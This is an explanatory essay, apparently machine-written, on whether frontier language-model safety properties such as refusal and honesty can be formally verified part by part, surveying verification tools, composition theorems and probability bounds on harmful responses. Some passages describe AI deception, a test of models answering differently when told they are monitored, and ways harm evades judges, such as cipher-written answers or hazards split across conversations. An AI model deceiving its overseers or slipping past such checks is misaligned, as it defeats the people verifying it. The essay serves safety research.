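# Whether the safety of frontier language models can be guaranteed component by component

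## What does it mean to guarantee a safety property part by part?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. Developers would like to promise, for instance, that such a model will refuse to help someone build a weapon. At present they support such promises mainly by testing many prompts and checking the replies. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, aims to prove that a program behaves as required on every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

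Nobody can guarantee a safety property for a frontier model as a whole. Some researchers therefore hope to prove smaller facts about parts of the model and then combine those facts into a guarantee about the whole. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how the models compute.

### How a transformer turns a prompt into text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is just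 the sum of the original token vector and whatever the earlier layers have added, and that it does no processing itself. They analyzed toy models of at most two layers, but large models share this basic layout.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information from one position to another. In "The nurse said she was late", it can carry information about "nurse" to the position of "she". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The second sublayer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second set of weights.

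After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. The software stops at an end-of-text token or a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

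Because the model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so almost no response is impossible unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens. A guarantee therefore usually has to set an upper limit on the probability that a model will say something, rather than rule it out entirely.

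*Kimi K3*, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It has 93 layers, a vector of 7,168 numbers at each position, and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Most of its layers contain 896 alternative MLPs, or "experts", and select 16 of them for each token, so even the set of parts used in a computation changes with the input.

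### The question a verifier asks

A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for someone to check. For a neural network *f*, it usually has the form "for every input *x* that meets condition A, the output *f*(*x*) meets condition B." A verifier is a tool that tries to determine whether this is true. It looks for a counterexample, which is an input that meets A but whose output does not meet B. If it can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification.

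In an early example from aviation, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes in a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses one of five advisories. One specification is, roughly, that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away and the angles and speeds lie within stated ranges.

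The problem is hard even for networks this small, which had 300 ReLU units each. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it has two states, and a naive proof may have to consider 2^300 combinations of them. Reluplex considered far fewer. But Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the networks grow.

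A language model also has an enormous input space. A vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows about 10^52 ten-token prompts, and Kimi K3 accepts prompts of a million tokens.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, though the distance to a frontier model remains very large. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks on which current tools compete. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, some twenty thousand times smaller than Kimi K3. Transformers fare worse. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses models of two and three layers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its proposers shrank them on purpose to make the task manageable. (A separate benchmark for image generation, with some transformer-based networks, reaches 68 million parameters but lets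 only five input numbers vary.)

Theory offers no general shortcut either. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one input. For the idealized transformers common in theoretical work, no algorithm can answer this in every case. With fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use, an algorithm exists, but in some settings the worst case takes at least exponential time. These worst-case results don't rule out a proof about a particular network, but they suggest that such a proof will have to use some special property of that network.

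### Three ways to cut a model into parts

Engineers who verify ordinary software face a milder version of the same problem, and a standard response is assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes its simplest rule, in which engineers first show that one component satisfies the desired property as long as some assumption about the rest of the system holds. They then show that the rest of the system satisfies that assumption. For example, they might show that a car's controller always brakes in time if the camera software reports an obstacle within half a second. If they also show that the camera software always does so, they have shown that the car brakes in time without analysing both programs at once.

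In that setting, a neural network is one component among several. A more ambitious approach applies the same reasoning inside a single network, which researchers have divided into components in three main ways.

One option is to leave the network whole and treat regions of its inputs as the components. A region can be as small as a single prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes one prompt at a time and computes proven upper and lower limits on the probability that the response passes a given check, for open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. A guarantee for the whole model also requires showing that the regions together cover every prompt that matters.

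Another option is to divide the model by layer. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) pairs each transformer block with a replacement in an explicit, inspectable format and records how far the two outputs differ. It then uses a theorem to add up the differences, weighting each by the most that later blocks could magnify it. Andric tried the method on GPT-2 small and on two Llama-type models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters.

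The remaining way to divide a network is by function. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) hold everything outside the circuit at constant values and prove that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. So far they have done this only for vision models commonly used in verification research. A safety guarantee would also require showing that the rest of the network cannot produce the unwanted behaviour by another route.

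However the parts are chosen, the method requires two things. The first is a component guarantee for each part, which is a claim with stated conditions that someone has proved or bounded with known confidence. The second is a composition step that derives the claim about the whole from the claims about the parts, which is possible only for some properties. This second step is easy to forget. A proof that each of 93 layers responds smoothly to small changes does not by itself show whether the model will explain how to culture a pathogen.

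The effort can also fail at the composition step. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that understanding how a model works led to shorter proofs about its accuracy. The models were one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Even in these simple models, small errors that followed no pattern accumulated over the proof and were a key obstacle.

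### What people mean by "guarantee"

Researchers use the word for claims of very different strength.

A universal proof covers every input in a stated set, with no exceptions. The aircraft results are of this kind.

A statistical bound comes from random samples and holds with a stated confidence. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 responses to one prompt and a judge finds none of them harmful. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a standard method for such cases, the Clopper-Pearson interval. With 99% confidence, it puts the probability of a harmful response below about 0.053%, or one in 1,900. A service that receives the prompt a million times could still give about 500 harmful replies without contradicting this bound. The bound also applies only to the sampling settings used. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues,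 the same model and prompt produced no harmful samples at a lower randomness setting and four at a higher one.

A measurement on a finite test set is weaker still, because it records only what happened on the inputs that someone tried. Andric issues a certificate for each block, meaning a record that lets someone else check a claim without redoing the work that found it. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, the evaluation that marked every block as certified used two prompts. Andric says openly that these certificates summarize data and don't guarantee anything about future inputs, but a reader who sees only the word "certified" could easily take it for a proof.

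A guarantee's strength is separate from its scope. A guarantee about a whole model is no stronger than the weakest step used to derive it. Wadhwa and colleagues compute sound bounds, meaning that the true value provably never crosses them, however loose they are. But each pair of bounds covers a single prompt. To make a claim about a whole distribution of prompts, they sample prompts from it, so the combined claim holds only with a certain confidence.

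Any such guarantee depends on how harm is identified. Nobody has a complete formal definition of harm, so verifying a language model relies on a stand-in, such as a list of banned words or a second neural network that classifies responses. If the classifier misses a dangerous answer, that answer counts as safe in the proof.

### Finding a behaviour and isolating it

Claims about parts of a model often confuse localization with separability. A behaviour is localized if changing a small part of the model strongly changes that behaviour. It is separable if the part responsible for it does little else, so that someone could change or check that part on its own.

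A property can be localized at a component without being separable there, as house wiring shows. Pulling the main fuse turns off the kitchen light. The light is localized at that fuse, because one small change there has a large effect on it. It is not separable there, because the fridge and the heating go off too. The switch by the kitchen door controls only the light. An experimenter who watched only the light could not tell the fuse from the switch. The difference matters for a component guarantee, because a claim about the fuse has to cover everything else on the same supply.

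### The two properties at issue, and the disagreement

The discussion mostly concerns two safety properties, refusal and honesty. Refusal means that when a prompt asks for hazardous help, such as instructions for a weapon, the response does not provide it. Honesty here has the narrow sense that the model does not deceive the people it deals with. Refusal looks like a condition on prompts and responses, although "hazardous" is hard to define exactly. Deception is harder to specify this way because the same false sentence may be a mistake or a lie, and a judge who reads only the response cannot always tell which.

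Researchers disagree about how far the approach can go. Supporters argue that complex systems generally become manageable in pieces, and that a proof about one part has value even while the others remain unproved. They can also point to Wadhwa and colleagues, who note that people generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible at their present scale, but who compute sound bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters, one prompt at a time. Sceptics reply that training never required a network to have clean internal boundaries. Its parts may store many overlapping features in the same dimensions and serve different functions in different contexts, in which case no short list of assumptions would describe what one part needs from the rest. They add that the results on large models cover only single prompts or tested prompts, while the proofs over whole regions of inputs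 concern much smaller networks. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) gives a discouraging theoretical result, that comparing two simplified transformers can take an exponential amount of memory, but still proposes trying the standard tools of automated verification on transformers.

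## Are refusal and honesty the kind of property that composes?

Some properties carry over from parts to a whole. If a machine has ten parts and each weighs less than a kilogram, the machine weighs less than ten kilograms. Safety can fail to carry over, as when two cleaning products that are safe when stored separately give off a poisonous gas when mixed. We can't tell which kind of property refusal and honesty are until someone defines them exactly. The evidence on this question consists mostly of theorems about abstract systems, and none of it comes from experiments on the inside of a language model of any size.

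### Writing down refusal

The obvious specification starts with a set of hazardous prompts. For each prompt *x* in that set, let *H*(*x*) be the set of responses that would really help with the hazard. The model refuses if its response to *x* never falls in *H*(*x*). Because sampling rules out almost no response, the workable version sets a limit instead: for every hazardous *x*, the probability of a response in *H*(*x*) is at most ε, where ε might be one in a million. (A model that answers everything with silence passes this test perfectly, so usefulness needs a specification of its own.)

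Since nobody can list *H*(*x*), the proof can only limit how often a judge, a person or a classifier, objects. If the judge objects to at most ε of all responses but misses a fraction *m* of the harmful responses that this model produces, the true rate of harm can be as high as ε/(1 − *m*). Missing a fifth of the harmful responses therefore raises the bound by a quarter. If the judge misses every harmful response of some kind, such as those written in a cipher, the proof gives no bound for that kind. In practice developers estimate *m* by having people check samples, so the guarantee depends on a statistical estimate even if every other step is a proof.

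### Writing down deception

In the everyday sense, a speaker deceives by saying something they believe is false to make someone else believe it. We can't tell from the text of a response alone whether it is deceptive. If an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the cheap flight is full, it may have old data, or it may be steering the customer to a more expensive flight.

Researchers have proposed less demanding definitions of deception. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't strictly require the system to have a goal of producing false beliefs, which helps because people disagree about whether today's systems have beliefs or goals at all. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025),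 also sets intentions aside and describes deception as an interaction over time in which a signaler sends a signal, a receiver forms a false belief and acts on it, and the signaler benefits.

Both definitions avoid the argument about machine minds, but they rely on conditions that a tool with only the network's weights cannot check. Whether a false belief forms depends on who is reading, and whether the system benefits depends on what someone takes its objectives to be.

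### Conditions on one run and conditions on many

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as the set of all its possible runs, called traces. A trace property is a condition that each run meets or fails on its own, such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". A safety property, in the paper's technical sense, is a trace property whose every violation involves a bad event that an observer could detect after finitely many steps and that nothing later can undo. Formally, every run that violates the property has a finite opening such that any run with the same opening also violates it.

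Strict refusal, with no harmful response ever, fits this description well. Once a response contains working instructions, no apology in the next paragraph takes them back. (This assumes a judge that does not change its verdict when it reads further.)

A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a system's runs, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on mean response time. One slow run doesn't violate that limit by itself, because the mean also depends on the other runs. The version of refusal with a limit ε is also a hyperproperty, since one harmful reply isn't enough to tell whether the model produces such replies once in a million times or once in ten. So a sampling model can hardly ever meet the strict form of refusal, which is a safety property, and the form it can meet isn't a trace property.

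Removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If an engineer narrows the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, it reveals the secret, even though it does nothing it couldn't do before. Something similar can happen when an operator stops a language model from choosing unlikely tokens. The remaining tokens become more probable, so the probability of a harmful response that is still possible may rise above ε.

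Refusal also becomes a hyperproperty when the hazard can be split across conversations. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares and must never output all *k* of them across its runs. A run that outputs only one share is not a violation by itself. Similarly, a user could get a weapon recipe by asking for one harmless-looking step in each of *k* separate conversations. Clarkson and Schneider call such a condition *k*-safety, because *k* runs are enough to prove a violation, and they show that one can always check it as an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. For a neural network, that means verifying something *k* times as large with *k* times as many inputs. If *k* isn't known in advance, this reduction no longer applies, and Clarkson and Schneider had no complete method for such cases.

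*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents, which act through software tools. Developers often control an agent with a guardrail that approves or blocks each action. Such a guardrail checks only a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that relates different runs.

How deception is classified depends on what counts as part of a run. If a run is just text, the 2023 definition is a condition on many runs, because "systematically" describes a pattern. It is not *k*-safety for any *k*, since a hundred false answers could be an unlucky stretch among a million true ones. A narrower test would ask the model the same question with and without a hint that someone is monitoring it, and require the same answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, two different answers prove a violation, so this requirement is 2-safety. The test catches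 only one kind of deception, because a model that tells the same lie with or without the hint would pass.

If a run includes the network's internal activations, and someone could reliably read from them what the model takes to be true, then "the model asserted what it represents as false" would be a condition on a single run. This is a large part of why people who want guarantees about honesty look inside models. But it requires a dependable way to measure belief, and whether a measurement is dependable is an empirical question, not a matter of definition.

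### The assume-guarantee rule

The car's controller and camera were an example of the assume-guarantee rule. In general, if one part, *M*₁, ensures *G* whenever *A* holds, and another, *M*₂, always ensures *A*, then the two together ensure *G*. In a transformer with 93 layers, *M*₂ could be the first 50 layers and *M*₁ the other 43. *A* would be a condition on the residual stream after layer 50, and *G* a condition on the final token scores.

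This rule applies to refusal almost trivially. Let *M*₁ be a filter that holds back each response until the judge has accepted it, and let *A* be no condition at all. Then nothing the judge would reject gets out, whatever the model does. Strict refusal, as defined by that judge, therefore composes without anyone having to prove anything about the model. The only difficulty is getting the judge right. Such a filter doesn't work for conditions that compare runs, for the reason that *Local Allow, Global Deny* gives.

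When each part feeds the other, engineers need a two-way version of the rule. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) gives one in which the first component guarantees *p* assuming that its surroundings deliver *q*, the second guarantees *q* assuming *p*, and together they deliver both, "under various technical conditions". Without those conditions, each component might meet its guarantee only as long as the other does, and both could fail from the start. A language model that generates text is a loop of this kind, since each token that comes out of the last layer goes back into the first.

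Rushby, a computer scientist who works on aircraft systems, was sceptical about how often the rule would apply. If two teams develop components without knowing about each other's work, it takes "good fortune or unusual prescience" for the assumptions of one to match the guarantees of the other. Rushby notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only whole airplanes and engines, because it has to consider how components interact in a particular system. Components can interact through pathways that nobody knew about, or in unexpected ways through known ones.

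Even very small designs have hidden assumptions. Rushby describes a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors compute the same function *f* of an input *x*, and a checker raises an alarm if their results differ. This fails if both processors break in the same way. An automated tool found a less obvious failure, in which a faulty distributor sends *y* to one processor and *z* to the other instead of *x*. Both processors work correctly, but *f*(*y*) happens to equal *f*(*z*), so they agree on a wrong answer. The processors can prevent this by passing their inputs to the checker as well. The tool found four assumptions behind this design in total.

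### Layers that nobody designed

It isn't clear that Rushby's objection applies to the layers of one network. Training adjusted all the layers at once, so layer 51 suits whatever layer 50 usually produces, without anyone having to predict that output.

But training left no record of what layer 51 needs. It fitted the layers to each other on the training data, so they work together most of the time. A guarantee also has to hold on prompts that resemble nothing in that data. Rushby's first remedy, partitioning, is missing too. Aircraft engineers use hardware and software to block every pathway between components except the ones in the design. A transformer instead has a residual stream that every layer reads and writes.

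Rushby's other remedy is to work out the weakest assumption under which a component still does its job, so that nobody has to guess it. For the last 43 layers, that assumption is the set of all residual streams from which those layers produce no harm. Computing that set exactly amounts to verifying the 43 layers, and someone would then have to prove that the first 50 layers always produce a residual stream inside it. Splitting the network saves work only if there is a condition, stronger than necessary but easier to state, that the first part meets and the second part can rely on. Logic alone can't settle whether trained networks have such conditions.

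### Two safe parts, one forbidden result

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities also gets that one". The closure of a set of capabilities is everything you have after applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

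The smallest case has two harmless capabilities, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a forbidden one, *q*, and a single rule:

*p*₁ and *p*₂ ⇒ *q*

A part that holds only *p*₁ can't use the rule, so its closure is just *p*₁ and it is safe. The same is true of a part that holds only *p*₂. Together, the two parts can use the rule, so their closure contains *q* and the union of two safe sets is unsafe. This happens because the rule requires both capabilities. If every rule needed only one capability, one of the parts could already reach anything the combined system could reach.

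Spera (2026) proves in a companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog*, that the framework is equivalent to the propositional part of Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules that database researchers have studied for decades. In Datalog terms, the theorem is that *q* may follow from the union of two databases even if it follows from neither alone. Spera's remark that any system with conjunctive rules will behave this way is slightly too strong, because a conjunctive rule is harmless if nothing forbidden depends on it.

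Spera acknowledges that the underlying fact is old, since security researchers have long known of attackers who combine harmless privileges into a harmful one. The paper's contribution is to apply this fact to AI agents and their tools. Of 900 recorded tool-using runs from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once.

A network can easily meet this condition, although the condition isn't about layers. Suppose two earlier components write *p*₁ and *p*₂ into the residual stream, each as a 0 or a 1. One ReLU unit that computes max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A frontier model has a vast number of units that could do something like this. A certificate that neither earlier component ever writes *q* would be true, but it wouldn't help, because a later unit could write *q* when both *p*₁ and *p*₂ are present.

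The framework is too simple for neural networks in one respect. Adding a fact in Datalog never cancels a conclusion, so in Spera's systems an extra capability can make a safe set unsafe but never make an unsafe set safe. Networks have negative weights, so one component can suppress what another would produce. If refusal works this way, adding a component can also make a harmful model safe. A verifier who examined the other components alone would reject them, even though the whole model is safe.

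### What security researchers learned about connecting systems

Computer security researchers had this argument in the 1980s and 1990s over a property called noninterference, which requires that what users with high clearance do has no effect on what users with low clearance see. The monitoring test for honesty has the same structure, with the hint about monitoring in place of the high-clearance users' actions.

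Noninterference can fail when a secret output is connected to a secret input. For example, suppose a device takes in two secret bits, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and generates a random bit *r*. It publishes *h*₁ ⊕ *h*₂ ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", and sends *r* out on a secret channel. Because *r* is random, the published bit also looks random and reveals nothing about the secret inputs. But connecting the secret output to the second secret input makes *h*₂ equal to *r*, so the device publishes *h*₁ ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r*. The two *r*s cancel, which makes the published bit *h*₁.

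McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, raised the problem that secure systems can become insecure when connected, and McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explained one of McCullough's examples. Each of two systems processes secret jobs and sometimes publicly announces "nothing to cancel" when it has no job waiting. Either system alone is secure in the required sense. When the two are wired in a loop, each passes its finished jobs to the other, so once a secret job has gone in, one of them always has a job waiting. If both make the announcement, an outsider knows that nobody has submitted a secret job. McLean calculated that a saboteur inside could use this to send out about 0.17 bits per symbol, even if each system alone leaked nothing.

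McLean traced the problem to feedback. The properties in the study generally survive when one system only passes its output to the next, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. A transformer meets that condition within one pass, since its layers only feed forward. McLean's construction even allows a signal to bypass a component unchanged, much as the residual stream does. But the theorems apply only if every component already has the property, and there is no reason to expect a layer to keep a hint about monitoring away from everything else, because attention exists to move information around. Feedback also returns from the second generated token on, when the model takes its own output as input.

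### Can stated conditions repair the damage?

A defender of the approach can correctly reply that these results rule out only naive composition, the step from "each part is safe on its own" to "the whole is safe". Research on noninterference supports this reply. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a property called restrictiveness that is preserved when secure systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee gave a method of connecting systems that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

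The repairs had drawbacks. McLean proposed a simple property, separability, that is preserved when components are connected with feedback. But it applies only where low-level events cannot affect high-level ones, which rules out many useful systems. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, observed that composable properties may be too restrictive for individual components. They preferred to state what each component relies on and what it guarantees, given how the components are connected. This approach returns to the assume-guarantee rule, which requires finding the assumptions.

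Spera's theorem has a repair too. A combination of parts is unsafe exactly when it includes some minimal unsafe set, meaning a set that reaches something forbidden but would stop doing so if it lost any one member. Listing all such sets can be hopeless. If a forbidden result takes 30 steps and there are two ways to do each, there are at least 2³⁰ of them, about a billion. (Spera also states that it is coNP-complete, and so presumably very slow in the worst case, to decide whether one given set is minimal. That can't be right unless a whole class of hard problems is easy, because one can compute the closure of the set and then repeat this with each member left out in turn.)

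But one can check a particular combination without the list by pooling the capabilities and computing a single closure. Given the rules, Spera's algorithm does this in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Engineers can write down many of the rules for a system of software tools. For a language model, the rules are whatever 93 layers of learned weights do, and nobody has listed them.

In the ReLU example, the missing condition is that *p*₁ and *p*₂ never reach this unit together. To state and prove it, someone would have to find the unit, work out what *p*₁ and *p*₂ mean, and show that no prompt brings them together. Removing *p*₁ or *p*₂ is not an option, because each might be necessary for ordinary answers about chemistry. Someone would also have to repeat this analysis for every route to *q*, check that small errors don't add up between layers, and redo much of the work after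 any further training.

### Harms without a formal specification

Some critics of formal verification think it fails at an earlier step, because the harms people fear most have no formal specification. A proof is about symbols, so to prove that a DNA synthesizer will never make anything harmful, someone would need a model that predicts what a new virus does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to specify, because a true sentence or a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where an answer will end up.

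Defenders answer that they don't need the claim being criticized. They proposed proving that the synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, which requires matching sequences, not simulating bodies. They add that engineers can design systems so that safety never depends on the part nobody can prove. For example, if no one can predict how long a search will take, the software can stop it after a fixed time and use a safe default. Where an assumption is unavoidable, they would state it openly so that others can challenge it, as cryptographers do. Many cryptographic proofs rely on the unproved assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

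These replies are good for the synthesizer but weaker for a chatbot. A machine can check a DNA order against a written list of forbidden sequences. Instructions in ordinary language can be paraphrased endlessly, so a list of forbidden texts would miss most of them, and the specification has to rely on a judge whose error rate is only estimated. It might help if developers did as cryptographers do and published the judge as a stated assumption, then invited people to break it. It is hard to see what a list for deception would contain, since no sentence is deceptive in itself.

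## Can inputs be certified one region at a time?

After choosing a judge of harm, a verifier still has to choose which prompts to make a claim about. There are far too many to check, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of exactly 20 tokens. But changing a single token in one of those prompts gives only about a million possible results (20 positions times 49,999 replacements), few enough for a computer to check.

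A local specification limits what the model may do on one prompt, or on one prompt and its near neighbours. An example is "for this prompt and every version of it with one token changed, the judge rejects at most one response in a million". Someone then has to combine the bounds for separate regions into one bound for the whole model.

### What sampling shows about one prompt

The simplest way to bound the risk on one prompt is to draw many responses. If the true probability of a harmful response is *q*, then *n* responses in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. A large *q* makes such a clean run unlikely. The Clopper-Pearson method sets the upper limit at the value of *q* for which a clean run has probability α/2, where 1 − α is the confidence. Solving for *q* gives

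*q* = 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*)

For 10,000 clean responses and 99% confidence, this gives the 0.053% from the earlier example. For large *n* the limit is close to 5.3/*n*, so a developer who wants a limit below one in a million needs about 5.3 million clean responses to one prompt, and the result applies only to that prompt.

Long runs of samples without a harmful response may also be hard to get. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the largest of the five, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. Some of these responses may have been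 wrongly judged harmful, since the judge was a language model. A judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag most requests at least once over that many samples.

Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to estimate rare harm with fewer samples. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful response that is a thousand times less likely under the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. These estimates don't bound the true probability, because 500 samples can easily miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

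### Following the tree of possible responses

A verifier with access to the model's token probabilities can do better than sampling. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree whose root is the empty response. Each branch adds one token and multiplies the probability of the response so far by that token's probability.

BEAVER, the tool from Wadhwa and colleagues, explores this tree in order of probability. It keeps a list of unresolved items, which at first contains only the empty response, and repeats the following steps:

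1. It takes the most probable item off the list.
2. If the item is a partial response, it runs the network once to get the probability of every possible next token, and puts all the extended responses on the list.
3. If the item is a complete response, it asks the judge to accept or reject it.

The probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the responses the judge has accepted, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. These bounds hold at every step, because every response the judge hasn't seen is either on the list or an extension of something on it.

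Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that is asked to list files and responds with a computer command. The judge rejects certain commands, including those that delete files or change permissions. The tool stops when nothing left on the list has a probability above 0.08.

| Runs of the network | Latest verdicts | Probability of an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | between 0 and 1 |
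| 3 | accepts two listing commands (0.30 and 0.18) | between 0.48 and 1 |
| 7 | accepts a harmless printing command (0.10) | between 0.58 and 1 |
| 8 | rejects a deletion command (0.09) | between 0.58 and 0.91 |

The remaining gap of 0.33 comes from many unlikely responses that the tool never resolved. No other method that expands one partial response per run could have reached the same tolerance in fewer runs, since any such method has to expand all the partial responses above 0.08.

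For the real experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary test requests with instructions written to provoke bad behaviour, and ran BEAVER on 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt "safe" if BEAVER proved that at least 90% of the probability goes to acceptable responses, "risky" if it proved that less than 90% does, and "open" if it could prove neither. Responses were limited to 32 tokens, a sentence or two.

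| Model (billions of parameters) | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4) | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (30) | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

One prompt took about two minutes. Working on 32 prompts at once, a single GPU (two for the largest model) finished all 300 in under 25 minutes, which is fast for sound bounds on a 70-billion-parameter model.

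The method is much better at proving danger than safety, though. A "safe" prompt may still produce an unacceptable response one time in ten, far more often than one in a million. Getting closer to that rate takes much more computation, because each tenfold reduction in the tolerance multiplied the number of network runs by five to seven. On the code task with the smallest model, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average from about 220 runs to 6,100 but narrowed the average gap only from 0.39 to 0.15. To save memory, the tool also discards unlikely branches and treats their probability as unresolved. That probability averaged about 2% in the code and toxicity runs, so with these settings the tool usually couldn't have proved a failure rate much below 2%.

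Refusals are especially hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a 30-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the toxicity task, 301 samples of its reasoning ended in a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer that followed as risky in 9 cases and as safe in one. A refusal can be phrased in many ways, each so improbable by itself that the tool leaves most of them unresolved.

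### Searching only for harm

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same tree but look only for harmful responses. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. They then average the model's internal activations for each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction that roughly indicates harm. Their program expands the partial responses that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. When the judge rejects a partial response, the program adds its whole probability to a running total, on the assumption that nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the harm.

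The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the direction is useless. A poor direction only means the search finds less.

In one experiment, Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the lower bound ranged from zero at the lowest randomness setting to about 3 × 10^-14 at the highest. In another, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was asked about robbing banks, and the bound reached about one in 750,000. Each experiment took around an hour on one GPU for all the randomness settings combined. The search also found an odd opening token after which the model gave harmful responses. The token was always among the model's ten most probable choices, but it was unlikely enough that ordinary sampling would almost never have found it.

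A lower bound can prove that a model breaks a limit, but not that it keeps to one, because the search may have missed any amount of harm. For example, if the limit for the bank question were one in a billion, a lower bound of one in 750,000 would show that the model fails. For Phi-4, sampling with the same small budget gave an upper limit of about 0.28 at 95% confidence, so the true probability could be anywhere between 3 × 10^-14 and 0.28.

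Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with the rival method on 50 prompts per task, using their own implementation of the rival. On the toxic-text task with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky and the rival method certified 20. The rival method can't certify a prompt as safe, by design.

Model checking, an older technique, has a similar limitation. A model checker explores the states of a system and computes the probability of reaching a particular kind of state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats each partial text as a state. To limit the number of states, it keeps only the most probable next tokens, for example enough to cover 80% of the probability, and sends the rest to a dead end. When Mistral-7B was given the opening "The player won because", the computed probability that the next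 five tokens would lean towards male terms was 3.65%. This computation required about 255,000 states and took 13 hours.

The figure is exact for the trimmed process but only a lower bound for the model. If each of five steps keeps 80% of the probability, only 33% remains at the end. Nobody has checked the other 67%, so the true figure could be close to 70%.

### From one prompt to its neighbours

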